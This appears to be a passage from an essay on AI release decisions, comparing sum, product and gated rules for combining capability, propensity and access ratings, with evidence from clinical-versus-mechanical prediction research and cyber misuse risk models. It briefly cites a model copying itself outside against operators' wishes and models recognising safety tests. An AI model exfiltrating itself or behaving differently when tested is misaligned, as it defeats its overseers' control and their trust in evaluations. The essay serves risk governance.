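Walt was trying to explain how governments choose allies, whereas AI companies need a rule for making their own decisions. If governments weigh aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions in some regular way, a theory of alliances should describe how they do it, even if they do it badly. A company's rule should instead reflect how harm comes about and how much of it people are willing to risk, so an accurate description of how companies weigh their evidence today could still be a bad rule to follow.

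Without a rule for combining factors, Walt's theory is harder to test, because the same four ratings can fit an alliance with either superpower, and an AI risk assessment is harder to reproduce or dispute. For example, two teams might review the same test results and reach opposite decisions about approving a model. If both write only that they considered the evidence as a whole, readers can't tell whether the teams rated the risk factors differently or combined the ratings differently.

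The comparison with Walt also fails in other ways. A government choosing an ally mostly needs to know which threat is greater, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the risk is acceptable. Holding back a safe model means losing money and some useful work, while releasing a dangerous one could be a disaster, so the company may reasonably prefer a rule that errs towards caution. A historian explaining the alliances of 1949 has no reason to err in either direction. Walt could also see whom each state allied with, whereas a company that holds a model back never finds out what the model would have done.

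### One agent under three rules

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent manage its customers' computer networks. On a scale from 0 to 10, reviewers rate the agent 9 for capability (how much damage it could do), 1 for propensity (how inclined it is to do harm unprompted) and 8 for access (how much it could reach).

The company considers a system that scores 5 on every factor barely acceptable, so the limit is 15 for a sum and 125 for a product. It could also put a gate on propensity, applying the sum only if propensity is at least 3 and ignoring the other factors otherwise. The table shows the result under each rule, and what happens if the reviewers have underrated propensity by a point or two.

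| Propensity | Sum | Product | Gate, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, hold back | 72, release | Below the gate, release |
| 2 | 19, hold back | 144, hold back | Below the gate, release |
| 3 | 20, hold back | 216, hold back | 20, hold back |

With the original ratings, a company that adds them would hold the agent back, while one that multiplies them would release it. Raising the propensity rating by one point would make the company that multiplies hold the agent back too, and propensity is probably the hardest of the three factors to measure.

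The rules also support different precautions. At a propensity of 2, cutting access from 8 to 6 lowers the product to 108, which is low enough for release. Under the sum, the company would have to lower access to 4. Under the gate, it wouldn't have to cut access.

With these limits, the sum never permits a release that the product forbids, because for any given total the product is largest when the three ratings are equal. A cautious company might therefore prefer the sum. But the sum would also forbid running a capable, hostile model on a sealed computer, since its ratings of 10, 10 and 0 add up to 20. Researchers may need to study that kind of model.

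### How the harm would come about

Some harms would come from the model's own actions, such as copying itself to an outside computer against its operators' wishes. To do this, a model needs the ability, the inclination and an outside connection. The harm doesn't happen if any of these is missing, so it makes sense to multiply the factors, preferably as probabilities, because a probability of zero has a clear meaning.

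In misuse, harmful intent is still necessary, but it can come from either the user or the model. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network supplies the intent, so the agent's propensity rating of 1 is not reassuring. The criminal may also supply some of the skill, and may supply the access by running the model on a private computer with extra tools. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that some user will attempt an attack and a 2 percent chance that the model would start one itself. If these are independent, the chance of at least one source of intent is 1 − (0.10 × 0.98), or 90.2 percent. A model with no harmful tendencies would lower that only to 90 percent.

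Misuse risk depends more on whether the model refuses requests. A model that does whatever its users ask is less likely to pursue its own aims but more useful to a criminal, so the same tendency can lower one risk and raise another.

Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. A more capable agent may be safer with respect to accidents because it is less likely to delete a customer's database by mistake, but customers may also trust it with more important databases. Walt had the same difficulty with power, which could be either a liability or an asset.

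*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes fault tree analysis, a technique engineers use to lay out such paths. The analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to every combination of causes that could produce it. Some causes must occur together and others can stand in for one another, so the tree determines where to multiply factors and where to treat them as substitutes.

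A single rule therefore probably won't work for all AI risks. A company can still add up the expected harm from different paths, much as Anthropic's formula adds up kinds of misalignment. But it needs to work out separately how capability, propensity and access combine in each path, because a rule that suits sabotage by the model will badly underrate the risk of misuse.

### Seventy years of formulas against experts

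The company could state its rule or let experienced people weigh the evidence without one. Psychologists have studied a similar choice since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' judgment. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish the clinical method, in which people think over the evidence informally and perhaps discuss it, from the mechanical method, in which they apply a fixed procedure such as an equation. By that definition, a meeting to decide whether to release an AI model is usually clinical, even if the participants have many test scores.

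Across 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that mechanical prediction was almost always equal or superior to clinical prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of research on health and behaviour, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, and clinical prediction in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

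According to the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, this is because people are good at choosing which factors matter and rating them, but bad at combining the ratings. In one study he cites, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then judged how severe each case was overall. These overall judgments had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the doctors' own ratings did predict survival. If that pattern held for alliances, Walt could have chosen his four sources of threat well and still judged them poorly when "taken together".

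More surprisingly, Dawes found that the weights hardly mattered. He used test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity to predict how highly faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, though only 23 students could be used for that comparison. Predictions using weights estimated from past students had a correlation of 0.38 when tested on other students. When the three measures were put on a common scale and weighted equally, the correlation was 0.48.

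Equal weights also beat the average judge in the four other studies that Dawes compared. Unlike estimated weights, they aren't partly tuned to accidents of the sample, and they don't require outcome data. Dawes recommended adding up the relevant factors even when nobody can measure the result they are meant to predict, such as whether a student will have a fulfilling career. An AI company faces much the same problem when it tries to predict catastrophes.

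### Where equal weights can fail

Dawes's argument requires that a higher rating on each factor predict more of the outcome, whatever the other ratings are. This can fail when the factors are jointly necessary. If propensity is zero, for example, extra capability does not make a model more likely to do harm by its own choice, but it still raises the sum of the ratings.

A sum can still rank a large batch of cases quite well even when the factors interact. If the three ratings are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 10, their sum and product have a correlation of about 0.85. Dawes reports an experiment in which the true value of each case came from multiplying three factors in pairs and adding the results. An equally weighted sum of the factors had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

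The errors are worst when one factor is near zero and the others are high. AI companies often appeal to such cases when they defend a release, arguing that a powerful model is safe because it is well behaved or has almost no access. A rule that works well on average is little help if it fails in these cases, where people most need it.

Dawes also warns that different weights give similar results only if the factors are not negatively correlated. Take two factors, X and Y, measured on the same scale. If they are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, so doubling the weight on one instead of the other makes only a moderate difference. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.5, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. Companies could easily create a negative correlation by giving the widest access to the models they trust most.

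Another limit is that a ranking doesn't show whether even the best option is acceptable. When critics objected that correlations don't reflect the consequences of mistakes, Dawes answered that most social choices are about picking the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough. That works for a university, which has to fill its places, but an AI company doesn't have to release even the least dangerous of its models, so it needs a defensible limit on risk as well as a ranking.

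### What a formula cannot know

The case for judgment starts with the lack of data. According to Dawes, estimated weights need roughly 15 to 20 observations per factor to do better than equal weights. With three factors (capability, propensity and access), that would mean 45 to 60 models, some of which would have to have caused catastrophes.

But the shortage of outcome data is an argument against estimated weights, not against equal weights or simple products. It also makes it harder for experts to learn from their mistakes. A doctor who misjudges patients can eventually learn from what happens to them, while a reviewer who approves 20 models without incident can't tell good judgment from luck.

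New factors are a better reason to keep people involved. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. AI reviewers keep finding new factors of this kind. A formula written before anyone noticed that models could recognise safety tests would have had no term for that ability, and would have counted good behaviour on those tests in a model's favour.

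Companies can also game a formula they know. In the worked example, the product rule permits release if the propensity is 1 and forbids it if the propensity is 2, so the company has a strong reason to repeat the test until the answer is 1. It could also train the agent on similar tests, lowering the rating without changing how the agent behaves elsewhere. Keeping some tests secret would help. But leaving the decision to judgment would not remove the incentive, since a company can choose sympathetic reviewers or show them the most flattering evidence. Outsiders would find that harder to detect than a changed number.

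### Twenty factors and no sum

Psychiatrists and psychologists who assess the risk of violence can use structured professional judgment, a method that falls between a formula and a free discussion. The best-known version, the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20), lists 10 factors from a person's history, five about their recent condition and five about their future circumstances. The assessor decides whether each factor is present, partly present or absent, then gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high risk.

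The HCR-20 deliberately sets no rule for adding up its 20 factors. Assessors are supposed to work out why a particular person might become violent, and they may decide that one factor alone justifies a high rating. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers typically convert the ratings to 0, 1 and 2, and sometimes total them, but only for research. Walt's four sources of threat are also a list of what to consider, but the HCR-20 adds a manual, defined ratings and decades of testing.

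*The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* (Chevalier, 2017) compared assessors' judgment with those research totals for the same people. It covered the HCR-20 and similar methods, using 69 samples with 10,871 people. The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that someone who later did the predicted thing, such as committing a violent act, had a higher score or rating than someone who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Accuracy was 0.701 for the assessors' overall ratings and 0.698 for the totals. The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples, five of which favoured the assessors.

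The judgments still contained some information that the totals missed. In the 23 samples where Chevalier could check this, among people with the same total, those judged one level higher in overall risk had nearly twice the odds of the predicted behaviour. This suggests that a company could reasonably keep both a score and a final judgment.

Neither should replace the list. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgments and found that total scores on such tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgment did. Together with Chevalier's result, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from making assessors rate the same defined factors, and that how the ratings are then combined matters less.

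That benefit is limited. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed research on patients discharged from secure hospitals. The second version of the HCR-20 and a tool that uses a fixed formula both scored 0.69, but 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias. Only one study reported whether the predicted probabilities matched how often violence occurred, which matters most to anyone who has to set a limit. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* is more discouraging. In a British sample, neither the individual factors nor the total score on the third version of the HCR-20 predicted very well who would be violent within a year.

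Violence is also common enough for researchers to test whether a factor belongs on the list. Ogonah and colleagues cite a reoffending rate of about 4 percent a year among discharged patients. AI companies can copy the format of the HCR-20, but they don't yet have comparable evidence for their own risk factors.

### Scenario models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to replace general ratings with an explicit model of each path to harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for a different kind of attacker, target and method. Every model multiplies four quantities:

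Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This rule covers misuse, so it uses the number of attackers and their attempts in place of the propensity that matters when a model acts on its own. It estimates the chance of success by breaking the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

If a thousand criminals each made four attempts a year, with a 1 percent chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four quantities by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to roughly $101 million, because the factors multiply. A company that looked at each factor separately might consider each increase modest.

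The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how the estimates would change for attackers using an AI model with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion between them. To cover all nine risk models, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts.

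Each expert gave a range as well as a best guess. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they drew a random value from each range, multiplied these values and repeated the process many times. This produced a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine models, AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage, and none of the four quantities alone accounted for most of the increase. The experts' estimates varied much more for the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than for the chances of success, and they varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts stayed close to the human ones on probabilities but often gave lower estimates for the other quantities, and were more confident. This is a problem if a company plans to use them as a cheap substitute for human experts.

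Multiplication makes such uncertainty worse. If each of the four estimates is typically off by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 4. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right. The models also depend on benchmarks, which can't distinguish better AI systems from existing ones that already solve every task.

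Like Anthropic's formula, the numbers still make disagreements easier to locate, and they also make forecasts easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage would prompt a review if losses stayed flat, while a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. They intend the method for loss of control and biological weapons as well, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, where they can start from records of the harm criminals have already done.

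### Reporting a verdict without agreed weights

Companies and their critics are unlikely to agree on weights soon, but a company can still make its verdicts easier to check, starting by naming the factor that decided the case. Under the product rule, the network agent's release depends entirely on its propensity of 1, because even if capability and access were both 10, the product would be 100, within the limit of 125. A reader who knows this can focus on the propensity tests. METR gave readers similar guidance in its review when it told them to watch the models' capabilities.

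The company can also fix its rule before it sees the results, including the limit and how many times it will run each test. Otherwise, it could add the scores, get an unwelcome total such as 18, and then decide that multiplying them was the better method. Reviewers should still be able to overrule the rule when they find a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the rule leaves out, as long as they record the original verdict and their reason for changing it. Dawes suggested that clinicians keep records of their own predictions so that they would remember the failures as well as the successes. Records of overruled verdicts would eventually show whether the exceptions were wise, at least for harms that happen often enough to count.

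Finally, the company can report whether other plausible rules lead to the same decision. If the agent's propensity is 3, the sum, the product and the gate all support holding it back, so the company doesn't need to settle which rule is best. If its propensity is 1, the rules lead to different decisions, and the company has to explain why the harm couldn't happen unless the agent had a harmful tendency. That explanation might be convincing for sabotage, but it would fail for misuse.

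Dawes describes a dispute that this kind of comparison would have done much to settle. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each factor and then weighted the three equally. The winning bullet was better than the existing one at stopping attackers and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so the case for replacing the old bullet with it did not depend on the weights. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet whatever the weights, so the weights mattered only for choosing among those eight. A new AI model will rarely be better than the old one on every risk factor, because it is usually more capable.
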